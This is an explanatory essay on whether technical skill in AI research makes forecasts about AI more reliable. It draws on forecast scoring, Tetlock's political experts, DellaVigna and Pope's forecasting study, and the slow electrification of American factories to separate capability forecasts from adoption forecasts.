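# Does technical skill in AI research make forecasts about AI more or less reliable?

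## What the question asks and how forecasts are scored

Governments, investors and journalists often ask the people who build artificial intelligence (AI) when it will be able to do a given task and how soon society will adopt it. This seems sensible, because the builders know the systems best. Sceptics argue that closeness to the research distorts judgment and that the most skilled researchers make unreliable forecasts. By late 2026, enough forecasts had reached their target dates to test the sceptics' view, at least in part.

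Technical skill here means ability in AI research. Nobody can observe it directly, so studies use publications, citations, seniority or a post at a leading laboratory as stand-ins. Forecasting skill is measured accuracy on past forecasting questions, whatever their subject, and a person can have plenty of one skill and little of the other. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that AI researchers know the subject but have no special expertise in forecasting. Superforecasters, the general forecasters whom tournament organisers pick for high accuracy on earlier questions, have expertise in forecasting but not in AI. According to the review, there is no empirical basis for weighing one kind of expertise against the other when the subject is human-level AI.

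The sceptics' view can mean any of three claims:

1. AI experts forecast AI worse than non-experts do.
2. Among AI experts, the most skilled forecast worst.
3. Technical skill improves forecasts of what AI can do, but not of how fast people take it up.

These two comparisons can give different results. AI researchers as a group could forecast much better than the public while the most eminent of them did worse than their juniors. Or shared enthusiasm could make the profession as a whole less accurate than the public, even though the best researchers were more accurate than their colleagues.

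### From capability to social effect

A forecast that "AI will do X by 2030" can refer to any of several events. Capability is what a system can do under test conditions. Deployment puts that capability into a product or service people can use, and adoption is the share of possible users, firms or tasks that use it. Effects on jobs, output or health come later still. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan illustrates a similar chain with programming in *AI as Normal Technology*: language models are the capability, an AI code editor is the product, individuals making simple apps are the early adopters, and software tailored to each person would be the eventual adaptation. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through the later part of this chain, which took decades for electricity in factories.

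Computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will exist and economists when the economy will change, as Sarma and colleagues note, so a researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, made this distinction in a famous failed forecast. He wrote in 1960 that machines would within twenty years be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who traced early AI forecasts to their sources for the funder Open Philanthropy, found that Simon's sentence begins with "Technologically". The next one begins with "Economically", and in it Simon expected people to keep their advantage in some manual work, some problem solving and face-to-face services. His date for the capability was badly wrong, but he did not forecast that machines would take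 all the jobs.

An invented example shows how much the later links matter. Suppose someone forecasts that within five years most hospitals will let an AI system adjust patients' drug doses without a doctor's signature. For that to happen, a system must be able to do it safely (probability 0.9), a company must bring a licensed product to market (0.5 if such a system exists), and most hospitals must adopt it (0.4 if the product reaches the market). The chance of all three is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.18.

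Someone with less technical knowledge might have put the capability at 0.7 and arrived at 0.14. A large advantage in technical knowledge therefore changes the forecast by four percentage points, and complete certainty about the technology would raise it only to 0.20. A mistake about hospitals has a much larger effect, since using 0.8 instead of the correct 0.4 doubles the forecast to 0.36. Mistakes can also cancel. A researcher who is much too doubtful about the technology (0.45) and much too hopeful about hospitals (0.8) also arrives at 0.18, and someone who sees only that number can't detect either mistake.

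Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor think AI's capabilities are easier to forecast than its social effects. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they cite a 2021 essay on what 2026 would look like by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. They call his predictions about the technology eerily accurate and those about its social effects mostly wrong in direction, which Kokotajlo has conceded. This fits claim 3, but it is only one essay by one forecaster, and Narayanan and Kapoor have argued for years that social effects are hard to foresee.

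### Scoring a forecast

A forecasting question can be scored only once it has resolved, meaning that its outcome is known. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead. He found that they were often too vague to judge, and that the information needed to check even the precise ones could be hard to find. Unlike "AI will transform medicine", the forecast "An AI system will score above 90 percent on this benchmark by 31 December" gives a date and a test. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems.

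For yes-or-no questions the usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. For a forecast of 80 percent:

- the event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- the event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Someone who answers 50 percent to everything scores 0.25 every time.

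The measure comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by writing down something other than what they believed. (His version adds up the gaps for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so its values are double those used here.) The algebra is short. If an event has a true probability p and the forecaster states f, the expected score is

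p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term on the right reaches its minimum of zero when f equals p, so forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has an 80 percent chance but announces 100 percent to sound decisive worsens their expected score from 0.16 to 0.20.

The forecaster cannot control the remaining term, p(1 − p). It is large for events near fifty-fifty and close to zero for near-certainties, so people who answer harder questions get worse scores. A fair comparison therefore requires forecasters to answer the same questions at the same time, or at least a simple baseline for each set of questions. In Brier's small example, it rained on three of ten occasions. A baseline forecast of 30 percent every time would have scored 0.21 on the scale used here, and the actual forecasts scored about 0.10.

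Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated person calls things 80 percent likely, about 80 percent of them happen. In the 85 rain forecasts Brier tabulated, it rained about half the time when forecasters had put the chance at 80 percent or more, so those forecasts were far too high. But a forecast can be well calibrated without being useful. Where it rains on three days in ten, forecasting a 30 percent chance every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be rainy.

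The Brier score also does not show the direction of an error. A forecaster who gives 80 percent to something that fails to happen and one who gives 20 percent to something that does happen both score 0.64, though the first expected too much and the second too little. The average size of errors in forecast dates has the same limitation. If two researchers each miss four milestones by five years, their average is the same even if one is always too early and the other is early twice and late twice. Only the first has a bias that a reader could correct by adding five years. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research treats bias and accuracy as separate properties in its guide for meteorologists. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, reports them under separate headings for a set of AI forecasts.

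The direction of a forecast's error matters because the usual complaint against AI researchers is that they promise too much too soon. A forecast date that proves too late is also an error, but it isn't evidence of hype. The blog Planned Obsolescence concluded that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts, which is an error of this kind. A researcher could easily give dates that are too late for capability and too early for adoption.

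### How the evidence can mislead

People remember and retell spectacular failures, so lists of famous AI predictions consist mostly of them. Some of the entries are doubtful. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years. Muehlhauser found that Minsky denied having said it, and the article had plenty of other errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Two years later a survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field when computers would reach adult human intelligence. Only 27 percent said within twenty years, and 42 percent said more than fifty. Muehlhauser judged that the early optimism was real but that the best-known quotations exaggerate it.

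Successful forecasts are forgotten sooner than failed ones. In the first edition of their textbook, in 1995, the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world's best player in 1997. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) give the details only in a footnote to *Forecasting AI Progress*. They suggest the forecast worked when most AI forecasts had not because chess ratings are a widely accepted measure, while "machine intelligence" has no such measure. A single success or failure proves little. A set of forecasts is more useful if someone chose them by a fixed rule before knowing the outcomes.

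Fame can also mislead people about who forecasts well. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) describes the experts whom leaders consult as people who stand out for reputation, experience and communication, which are not measures of accuracy. Even a celebrated correct prediction can be a bad sign. When a crash comes, an economist who overreacts to news and constantly predicts booms or crashes will have predicted it, while one who weighs the news soberly and forecasts something near the average each year will not. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) derives this result from a formal model and finds data consistent with it in two laboratory experiments and in the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasters. An AI researcher who became famous by backing an unpopular method early may have unusually good judgment, or may just bet boldly. A full record of forecasts, including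 misses, is a much better guide. In the tournaments that *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) analyses, past accuracy predicted a forecaster's current accuracy better than any of the signals taken from written reasoning.

The last trap can make technical skill look less useful than it is. A study that includes only AI researchers may find no link between citations and accuracy even if technical knowledge helps forecasting, because everyone in the sample already has a great deal of it. Statisticians call this range restriction, and *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests* (2017) warns that a low correlation in a selected group is not enough to show that a trait is unrelated to performance. As an invented example, suppose technical skill correlates 0.5 with forecasting accuracy across the whole population, and the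 researchers in the study vary in skill only a quarter as much as the population does. If the other causes of error stay the same, the correlation inside the study falls to about 0.14, which a sample of fifty people could not distinguish from zero.

Small differences in expertise may still be useful for forecasting. *Are All Experts Equally Good?* (2018) tests whether the past records of analysts who estimate company earnings help predict how accurate their next estimates will be. The differences in expertise were minor, but the resulting forecasts were 20 to 30 percent more accurate than the analysts' consensus.

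### What would count for and against each claim

To show that AI experts forecast worse than non-experts, a study would have to ask both groups the same questions at the same time and find that the experts scored worse once the outcomes were known. A tie or a better score for the experts would count against the claim. Philip Tetlock's work on political experts is the best-known attempt at such a comparison. The choice of non-experts matters a great deal. If AI researchers lose to superforecasters, that may show only that forecasting skill is valuable, since only the superforecasters were selected for it. The results would suggest that technical knowledge makes forecasts worse only if ordinary educated outsiders beat the researchers, or if superforecasters with AI training lost to equally skilled ones without it.

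The claim that the most skilled experts forecast worst is supported only if accuracy falls as skill rises within the profession, in more than one sample. A finding that accuracy rises with skill is strong evidence against the claim, because the restricted range of skill within a profession makes such a link harder to detect. Finding no relationship also counts against the claim, but leaves open whether skill helps. The answer can also depend on how skill is measured, so any claim that skill hurts forecasts has to specify the kind of skill. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* (Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman, 2017) found that scientists with a higher h-index, a measure of how much others cite their papers, forecast more accurately, while those with more expertise in the specific topic forecast less accurately.

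To test the claim that technical skill improves forecasts of AI capability but not of adoption, the same people must answer separate questions about each. The claim would be supported if more skilled people forecast better on the capability questions but not on the adoption questions. If they did better on both or on neither, that would count against it.

A study of ordinary size could find that expertise clearly improves forecasts of capability but detect no benefit for forecasts of adoption, even if it improves both. In the hospital example, suppose the expert's probabilities are exactly right. On the capability question, saying 0.9 instead of 0.7 improves the expected Brier score by 0.04, and about 36 independent questions like it would separate the expert from the novice by two standard errors, the usual statistical standard. On the question about wide use, saying 0.18 instead of 0.14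 improves the expected score by only 0.0016, and meeting the same standard would take roughly 1,500 questions. A conditional question avoids this problem, for example "If a licensed product exists by 2028, what share of hospitals will use it by 2031?" The answer depends much less on whether the technology arrives, so forecasts of it measure more directly how well researchers understand hospitals.

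## Experts outside AI: political forecasts and predicted experiments

In two large studies outside AI, researchers asked experts and people with less expertise the same questions, then scored their answers against what happened. One study was about world politics and the other was about an experiment on pay and effort. The experts did no worse than ordinary outsiders in either study, but beyond a fairly low level, more expertise added little or no accuracy.

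### Tetlock's political experts

During the Cold War, the psychologist Philip Tetlock sat on a committee where renowned experts made confident predictions that contradicted one another. Counterarguments didn't change their minds, so he decided to check experts' forecasts against what happened, and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) reports that 284 experts, with an average of more than 12 years in their specialities, made 82,361 probability estimates over 20 years. They worked in politics, universities, business and journalism, and answered questions both inside and outside their own fields, according to WNYC's *The Guessing Game*, a radio interview with Tetlock. The Long Now Foundation (2007) puts the total at 28,000 forecasts. The two totals roughly agree if each forecast gave probabilities for three possible outcomes.

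*Expert Political Judgment* describes the basic format, in which experts rated three outcomes on a scale from 0 to 10 and the ratings were supposed to add up to 10. For example, the outcomes might be that a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, or that economic growth would be below 1.75 percent, between 1.75 and 3.25 percent, or higher. Someone who knows nothing can spread the ten points evenly, which gives a baseline that experts ought to beat.

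Overconfidence makes it surprisingly hard to beat a forecast that gives every outcome the same probability. Suppose an expert picks the right one of three outcomes half the time, compared with a third by chance. If we score each forecast by adding up the squared differences between the probabilities and what happened, lower scores are better and equal probabilities always score 0.67. An expert who gives the favourite 80% and the others 10% each scores 0.06 when the favourite wins and 1.46 when it loses. The average is 0.76, which is worse than equal probabilities. If the same expert gives the favourite 50% and the others 25% each, the average is 0.625, which is better than equal probabilities.

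In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that the book's major finding was that experts were seriously overconfident. Events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15 percent of the time, and more than a quarter of the events they called certain did not happen.

How well the experts in Tetlock's study did depends on the comparison. In their 2009 paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the psychologists Kahneman and Klein thought it clear that the experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. The experts also did worse than simple statistical rules, such as predicting that each outcome will happen as often as it has in the past or that the latest trend will continue. But they did better than Berkeley undergraduates working from short briefings.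 Collins's review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, concludes that experts are bad and others are worse. Tetlock himself objected when people used his book to justify ignoring expert opinion on Brexit, which he called a dangerous misreading in an interview with 80,000 Hours, *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*.

Menand's *Everybody's an Expert* reports that specialists were not significantly more reliable than non-specialists about the region they studied. Tetlock saw no reason to think that contributors to the top journals read an emerging situation better than attentive readers of the *New York Times*. Menand also says that knowing a lot can make a forecaster less reliable. But the passage he quotes from Tetlock's book describes only "diminishing marginal predictive returns for knowledge", which means that each further year of study still helps,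 only less than the year before.

Expertise hurt accuracy mainly among experts who explained events through a single grand theory. Tetlock called them hedgehogs and called those who drew on several ideas foxes, names he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Foxes often said "maybe" and used words like "however" when they explained a forecast. According to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, they had modest but real insight into the future. A chapter summary by the investment research site CXO Advisory adds that the foxes' advantage held at short and long range, and among both specialists and non-specialists, though even the most foxlike were far less accurate than formal statistical models. Hedgehogs did notably badly when forecasting far ahead in their own speciality. One explanation is that they used what they knew to defend their theory, so more knowledge made them less flexible.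 On this evidence, expertise hurts accuracy when experts hold a rigid theory and forecast far ahead.

Famous experts were also more overconfident than obscure ones. This may be because editors and television producers prefer guests who sound sure of themselves, rather than because fame makes experts overconfident.

Later studies by Tetlock and others found that knowledge helped more. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead on topics where specialists had no advantage at short range. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues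 found that political knowledge was among the traits that predicted accuracy in a tournament with 743 participants and 199 world events. The participants were not all professionals, so they probably differed more in political knowledge than the 284 experts did, which would make the effect of knowledge easier to detect.

### Academics who forecast an experiment

People can dispute whether the questions in political forecasting studies were fair. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, the economists DellaVigna and Pope (2017) studied forecasts of a single set of precisely measured outcomes. Nearly 10,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, spent ten minutes alternately pressing the "a" and "b" keys and scored a point for each pair. Each worker saw one of 18 versions of the instructions, which differed in a single paragraph. Some versions offered money per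 point, some offered a donation to the Red Cross, and some only stated that many others had scored more than 2,000 points.

The forecasters learned the average score for three versions: 1,521 points with no bonus, 2,029 with a bonus of 1 cent per 100 points, and 2,175 with 10 cents per 100 points. They then forecast the average for each of the other 15. DellaVigna and Pope contacted 314 academic economists and psychologists, and 208 gave a full set of forecasts. Students and online workers answered the same questions. To prevent leaks, DellaVigna and Pope did not look at the full results until the academics had answered.

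| Forecasters | Number | Average individual error (points) | Error of the group's average forecast (points) | Average individual rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 208 | 169 | 93 | 0.41 |
| Doctoral students | 147 | 168 | 92 | 0.48 |
| Undergraduates | 158 | 188 | 88 | 0.45 |
| Business students (MBA) | 160 | 198 | 101 | 0.37 |
| Online workers | 762 | 272 | 147 | 0.42 |

Academics made clearly smaller errors than the lay groups. The online workers did worse than random guesses between 1,500 and 2,200, which would have missed by 224 points on average. But academics were no better at ranking the 15 incentives from least to most effective, which the last column measures (1 is a perfect order and 0 is chance). The online workers' average forecast got the order almost exactly right, with a correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.83 for the academics.

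The two results are consistent because many lay forecasters underestimated every result. A quarter of the online workers underestimated the overall average by at least 200 points, perhaps because the sliders on the survey page started at the left. Almost no academic was that far off. Professional knowledge helped academics estimate the general level of the scores, but it didn't help them judge which incentive works best.

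Among the academics, the usual signs of expertise did not go with greater accuracy. Associate professors missed by about 24 points more than assistant professors, and full professors by about 16 points more, though these gaps shrink and are no longer statistically significant once the analysis includes citations, field and experience with the online platform. The least-cited third of academics was the most accurate. Having published on a particular incentive did not improve accuracy either, and the data rule out an improvement of even 9 points, about 5 percent of the average error. Eminent professors did not rush the survey, and controlling for effort left the results unchanged, which counts against the explanation that they were too busy to take it seriously. In the journal version, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) also report that citations, rank, field and experience with the platform do not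 correlate with accuracy.

Range restriction, the difficulty of detecting an effect among people who are very similar, may explain part of this. DellaVigna and Pope fitted a statistical model that sorts forecasters into an accurate type and a type whose forecasts are noisier and much too low. The model puts 89 percent of the academics in the accurate type but only 32 percent of the online workers. Most academics already had whatever the workers lacked, so full professors could not have much more of it than assistant professors. Even so, the estimates associate higher academic rank with slightly less accurate forecasts.

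Experts can also make the same mistake. One version of the task paid one cent for every 1,000 points, and behavioural economists know the argument that one should pay enough or not at all. The academics' average forecast was 1,657 points, but the workers scored 1,883. Averaging the forecasts could not remove this error because so many of the academics guessed too low. DellaVigna and Pope suggest that such a shared error may come from misreading the literature in the same way. They later repeated the task with other volunteers and found similar results, as Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* describes. The behavioural experts they consulted had expected the results to vary more.

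Accuracy on one easy question, about a bonus of 4 cents per 100 points, predicted accuracy on the rest. Anyone could estimate the answer from the known results for 1 cent and 10 cents. DellaVigna and Pope used accuracy on this question, along with measures of confidence and effort, to pick out the most promising fifth of the students. On the remaining questions, these students missed by 148 points on average and the academics by 175. The academics had wrongly expected highly cited colleagues to do better than the rest and doctoral students to do worse.

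DellaVigna and Pope warn against generalising too far, because the task was artificial and the forecasters spent minutes rather than weeks on it. Experts might do better where institutional detail matters, as in health insurance.

### Why expertise may not help

Overconfidence is the best-documented explanation for Tetlock's results. Kahneman and Klein argue that people feel confident when their information is consistent, even if it is sparse and redundant. An expert with a rich theory can make almost any set of facts seem consistent. But experts are not always overconfident. DellaVigna and Pope asked the academics in their study how many of their 15 forecasts would be within 100 points of the truth. The academics expected about six, which was correct, and thought their colleagues would do slightly better.

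A related explanation is the inside view, which Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo described in 1993. A forecaster who takes the inside view works from the details of the case at hand, such as the plan, the obstacles and the likely next steps. One who takes the outside view ignores most of these details and looks at how similar cases turned out. Kahneman and Lovallo's example is a team Kahneman was on that was writing a school curriculum. Its members, including an expert on curricula, estimated that they would finish in 18 to 30 months. When someone asked the expert about comparable teams, he recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and that the rest had taken at least seven years. The team finished eight years later.

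The expert already had the information he needed but did not use it until somebody asked. Experts know the most details, so they may be the most tempted to take the inside view. One anecdote cannot establish that. The success of statistical rules is better evidence, because such rules are the purest form of the outside view. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared professional judgment with mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies, the professionals did better in 8, and there was no difference in 65.

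Impressive details also lead people to make extreme forecasts. Kahneman and Klein ask what final grades to expect from a student who could read fluently at age four. Most people guess grades as exceptional as her early reading, even though early reading is only loosely related to later grades. If the correlation were 0.3 (an invented figure), we should expect a child two standard deviations above average in reading to get grades only 0.6 standard deviations above average. Someone who watches an impressive demonstration of a new system and predicts equally impressive sales makes the same mistake.

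Some forecasts go wrong because experts cannot imagine being beginners. In *The Curse of Expertise* (1999), the psychologist Pamela Hinds asked people with different amounts of experience how long novices would need for a complex task. The most experienced people made the worst predictions, underestimating the time. People with intermediate experience may predict it best. Hinds found the same pattern in a second study, where she varied the participants' expertise herself, which makes it less likely that the experts just happened to be poor at guessing. Methods meant to correct the bias did not help the experts much. The consultancy Think Insights suggests that seniority does not cure the bias because junior staff are reluctant to tell a senior colleague that something made no sense, and the colleague takes their silence for understanding. This explanation is plausible, but Think Insights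 gives no data for it.

Economists had measured a similar bias ten years earlier. In *Curse of Knowledge*, Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber model what happens when informed people estimate the guesses of uninformed ones:

informed person's estimate = w × (what the informed person believes) + (1 − w) × (what the uninformed person believes)

A w of 0 means no bias, and a w of 1 means informed people assume that everybody knows what they know. Suppose insiders have information that a company will earn $4 a share, while outsiders would guess $2. With w at 0.5, an insider would expect the outsiders to guess $3. In the experiments, students with extra information about real companies showed the bias, and trading in a market cut it by about half.

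DellaVigna and Pope found something similar. Online workers who did the key-pressing task before forecasting missed by 24 points more than those who had not tried it, although the academics had expected practice to help. Doing a task can apparently make it harder to forecast how others will perform.

### Where experts do forecast well

Expertise can still be valuable. Kahneman, known for demonstrating errors of judgment, and Klein, known for studying skilled firefighters, spent several years looking for where they disagreed and found little disagreement. Both concluded that professionals develop trustworthy intuition only when their environment is regular enough to contain valid cues and they can learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, warn against judging expertise by the quality of the reasoning alone, since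 an astrologer can reason eloquently and consistently without predicting anything.

Nurses in intensive care for newborns meet both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, and researchers who interviewed them identified the signs they used, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. Weather forecasters also meet both conditions, because they soon learn whether their forecasts were right. But they are better at forecasting routine temperature and rain than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill within a profession fractionated expertise, and think it is the rule in most professions. Financial analysts, for instance, may judge well whether a company will succeed but not whether its shares are underpriced.

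Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasts at the opposite extreme. They blame the failure of Tetlock's experts on the task, which they call simply impossible because large historical developments are too complex to foresee. This may be too strong, since foxes had some real insight and specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons. But if Kahneman and Klein are mostly right, Tetlock's study provides little evidence about whether expertise spoils judgment, because extra knowledge can't help with an impossible task.

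### Which setting AI forecasting resembles

AI researchers constantly guess whether a change to a model will raise its score, and they often find out within days or weeks. Over a career they see many results. Forecasting next year's benchmark scores is therefore a little like forecasting the weather, as long as next year's methods behave like this year's. The arrival of human-level AI is more like Tetlock's long-range questions, because it can happen only once and forecasters have no earlier cases to practise on.

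Forecasters of adoption can learn from the many technologies that have spread or failed to spread, but AI researchers do not usually do so. The people who train a model seldom find out why a hospital declined to buy it. They resemble the analysts who understand the company but not the share price. Hinds's work suggests a further handicap, because a forecast of adoption depends partly on how quickly beginners learn to use a product. Both points give some reason to expect claim 3, that technical skill helps in forecasting what AI can do but not how widely it is adopted, though neither is evidence from AI.

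Academics with higher rank or more citations did not forecast better in DellaVigna and Pope's study, but more cited cancer researchers did in Benjamin and colleagues' study. It would be unwise to assume either pattern holds for AI researchers without checking. A test of forecasting itself looks more dependable than credentials, since DellaVigna and Pope learned something useful from even one easy question.

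Statistical rules are suited to only some forecasts about AI. Kahneman and Klein note that such rules need a body of similar cases and conditions that stay much the same. Earlier technologies provide a reasonable set of cases for forecasting how AI will be adopted, but there is no comparable set for forecasting the first machine that can do every human job. Forecasts that extend a trend in benchmark scores will be wrong if progress speeds up.

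AI researchers also differ from political experts because they help produce the outcomes they forecast. A laboratory's staff may know about a system months before anyone else. In politics, experts with access to classified material did no better than other experts. But a working model that the forecaster has already tested is a much better guide to the future than a secret report about a foreign government.

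The case against hedgehogs may apply to AI least well of all. According to CXO Advisory, hedgehogs scored badly in politics partly because they predicted too much change. Most governments and borders stay the same in most years, but AI capabilities have changed quickly for years. A researcher whose one big idea was that larger models would keep getting better could have forecast benchmark scores very well, but gone badly wrong by applying the same idea to hospitals.

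## From working technology to wide use: factory electricity and generative AI

Someone can understand a machine perfectly and still have little idea when most people will use it. That depends mainly on the buyers, who may already have older equipment that still works and staff who know how to run it. Electric motors took about thirty-five years to overtake steam in American factories, and historians have explained much of the delay.

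### Electricity in American factories

In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David (1990) observes that some engineers around 1900 foresaw how electricity would transform factories, shops and homes. They were right, but most of these changes were decades away. David suggests that an observer in 1900 could have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". In 1899, only 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors made up less than 5 percent of the power capacity that drove factory machinery.

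Motors had been on sale for years by then. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) dates the first use of electricity to drive factory machinery to about 1883, and the first reliable motors of more than one horsepower to 1885. The table combines figures from Devine and David with later ones from *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999).

| Year | Electric motors' share of the power driving factory machinery |
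|---|---|
| 1889 | about 0.3% |
| 1899 | under 5% |
| 1919 | just over 50% |
| 1929 | nearly 80% |

Much of the delay came from the design of the old factories. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor, and leather belts carried the power to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were running, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room.

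Manufacturers first used electricity by replacing the steam engine with a large motor and keeping the shafts and belts. In some textile mills, a single motor drove more than a thousand looms. The switch changed little on the factory floor, and in plants that needed a lot of power, steam was still cheaper in the early 1890s. Group drive came next, with each motor turning a short shaft for a few related machines. Only unit drive, with a separate motor for each machine, made the shafts unnecessary.

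Without shafts overhead, a factory could be a lighter, single-storey building with its machines arranged in the order of the work. Materials moved through it faster, and one department could stop without stopping the rest. But a manufacturer usually had to build a new factory to get the full benefit. David and Wright think adoption was slow before the 1920s largely because it did not pay to replace old plants that still worked. For about three decades, manufacturing output had grown by less than 1 percent a year relative to the labour and capital it used. From 1919 to 1929 the figure was more than 5 percent a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

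Electricity was not the only cause of the productivity gains. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the First World War, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. That gave employers a strong reason to use labour more efficiently. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) provides more direct evidence of electricity's own effect. It compares manufacturers in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926 and finds that those that electrified increased their productivity and output relative to those that did not. The delays in adoption suggest that better power transmission and financial markets were important.

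An expert on motors could have foreseen only part of this. Some engineers did understand the factories. H. C. Spaulding, a mechanical engineer, realised that manufacturers did not yet see electricity as a way to distribute power inside a plant, and he recommended group drive. But nobody could have learned from studying motors that a war would end mass immigration, or that electricity companies would largely escape regulation by town governments and build the regional networks that made power cheap.

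### The adoption curve

Economists often describe the spread of a technology with a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S:

a(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here a(t) is the share of possible users who have adopted the technology by time t, m is the date when half of them have, r is the yearly growth rate while adopters are few, and e is about 2.718. An r of 0.2 means the number of adopters at first grows by roughly 20 percent a year. Growth slows later because fewer non-adopters remain.

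Rearranging the equation shows how long adoption takes:

ln(a / (1 − a)) = r(t − m)

At 10 percent adoption, a / (1 − a) is 1/9, and its natural logarithm is about −2.2. At 90 percent adoption, the ratio is 9 and the logarithm is about 2.2. The logarithm therefore has to rise by about 4.4. It rises by r each year, so going from 10 to 90 percent adoption takes about 4.4 / r years. At a rate of 0.2 a year, that is about 22 years.

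| Growth rate r (per year) | Years from 10% to 50% | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 15 | 29 |
| 0.20 | 11 | 22 |
| 0.25 | 9 | 18 |
| 0.30 | 7 | 15 |

A small error in the rate moves the predicted date by years. Someone who assumes 0.25 when the true rate is 0.20 will expect 90 percent adoption more than four years too soon.

Early figures can be a poor guide to the rate. On this curve, electricity's share of factory power grew at a rate of about 0.3 a year between 1889 and 1899. An engineer who extended that trend would have expected electricity to reach half of factory power in about 1909, but it took until about 1919 because the rate over the twenty years after 1899 was only about 0.15. The curve in this form also assumes that everybody eventually adopts. If only 60 percent ever will, the whole curve is 0.6 times as high, and the early figures may fit either version.

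### What sets the rate

How quickly a technology like AI comes into wide use depends largely on cost, complementary investment, retraining, liability, regulation and trust. Complementary investment is spending on the other things that make a technology useful, such as the single-storey factories that suited electric motors. For a bank adopting AI, it might mean reorganising customer records and rewriting procedures. The bank must also retrain its staff, find out who pays when the system makes a costly mistake, satisfy its regulator and persuade customers to accept the result.

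AI researchers are likely to know how much it costs to run a model and how quickly that cost is falling. They also know something about how often systems fail, which affects trust and liability. They are much less likely to know how a bank stores its records, what its insurer will cover or which decisions the regulator wants a person to sign off on. They could find out by asking the bank, but they would not learn these things by becoming better at AI research.

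Programming is an exception, since AI researchers write code themselves and can watch their colleagues adopt AI tools. But this may mislead them about adoption elsewhere, because a software team can change its tools much faster than a bank can change its procedures.

### The dispute over AI

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly in uses where mistakes have serious consequences. They made this case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity, and restated it in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They expect slow effects even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly, so they think neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about the forecast.

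Narayanan and Kapoor reason that many of the limits come from organisations and laws, so better technical design of AI systems cannot remove them. Air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone can see how much the delay costs. They also argue that in competitive fields such as legal services, faster work may just lead each side to do more of it, with little benefit to society.

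Narayanan and Kapoor also think common statistics exaggerate how fast AI is spreading. A company can deploy a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but that doesn't mean they use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users used one on any given day. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but a year later it had apparently grown only to 200 million. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant deployment has probably made AI spread slightly faster.

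*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor's view, agrees that diffusion can be slow in safety-critical fields but argues that they use such points to understate AI's impact. The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, estimates how long it will take to get from the first AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs to AI actually doing half of them. In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026, he gives a 25 percent chance that this gap will be shorter than three years and a 50 percent chance that it will be shorter than ten.

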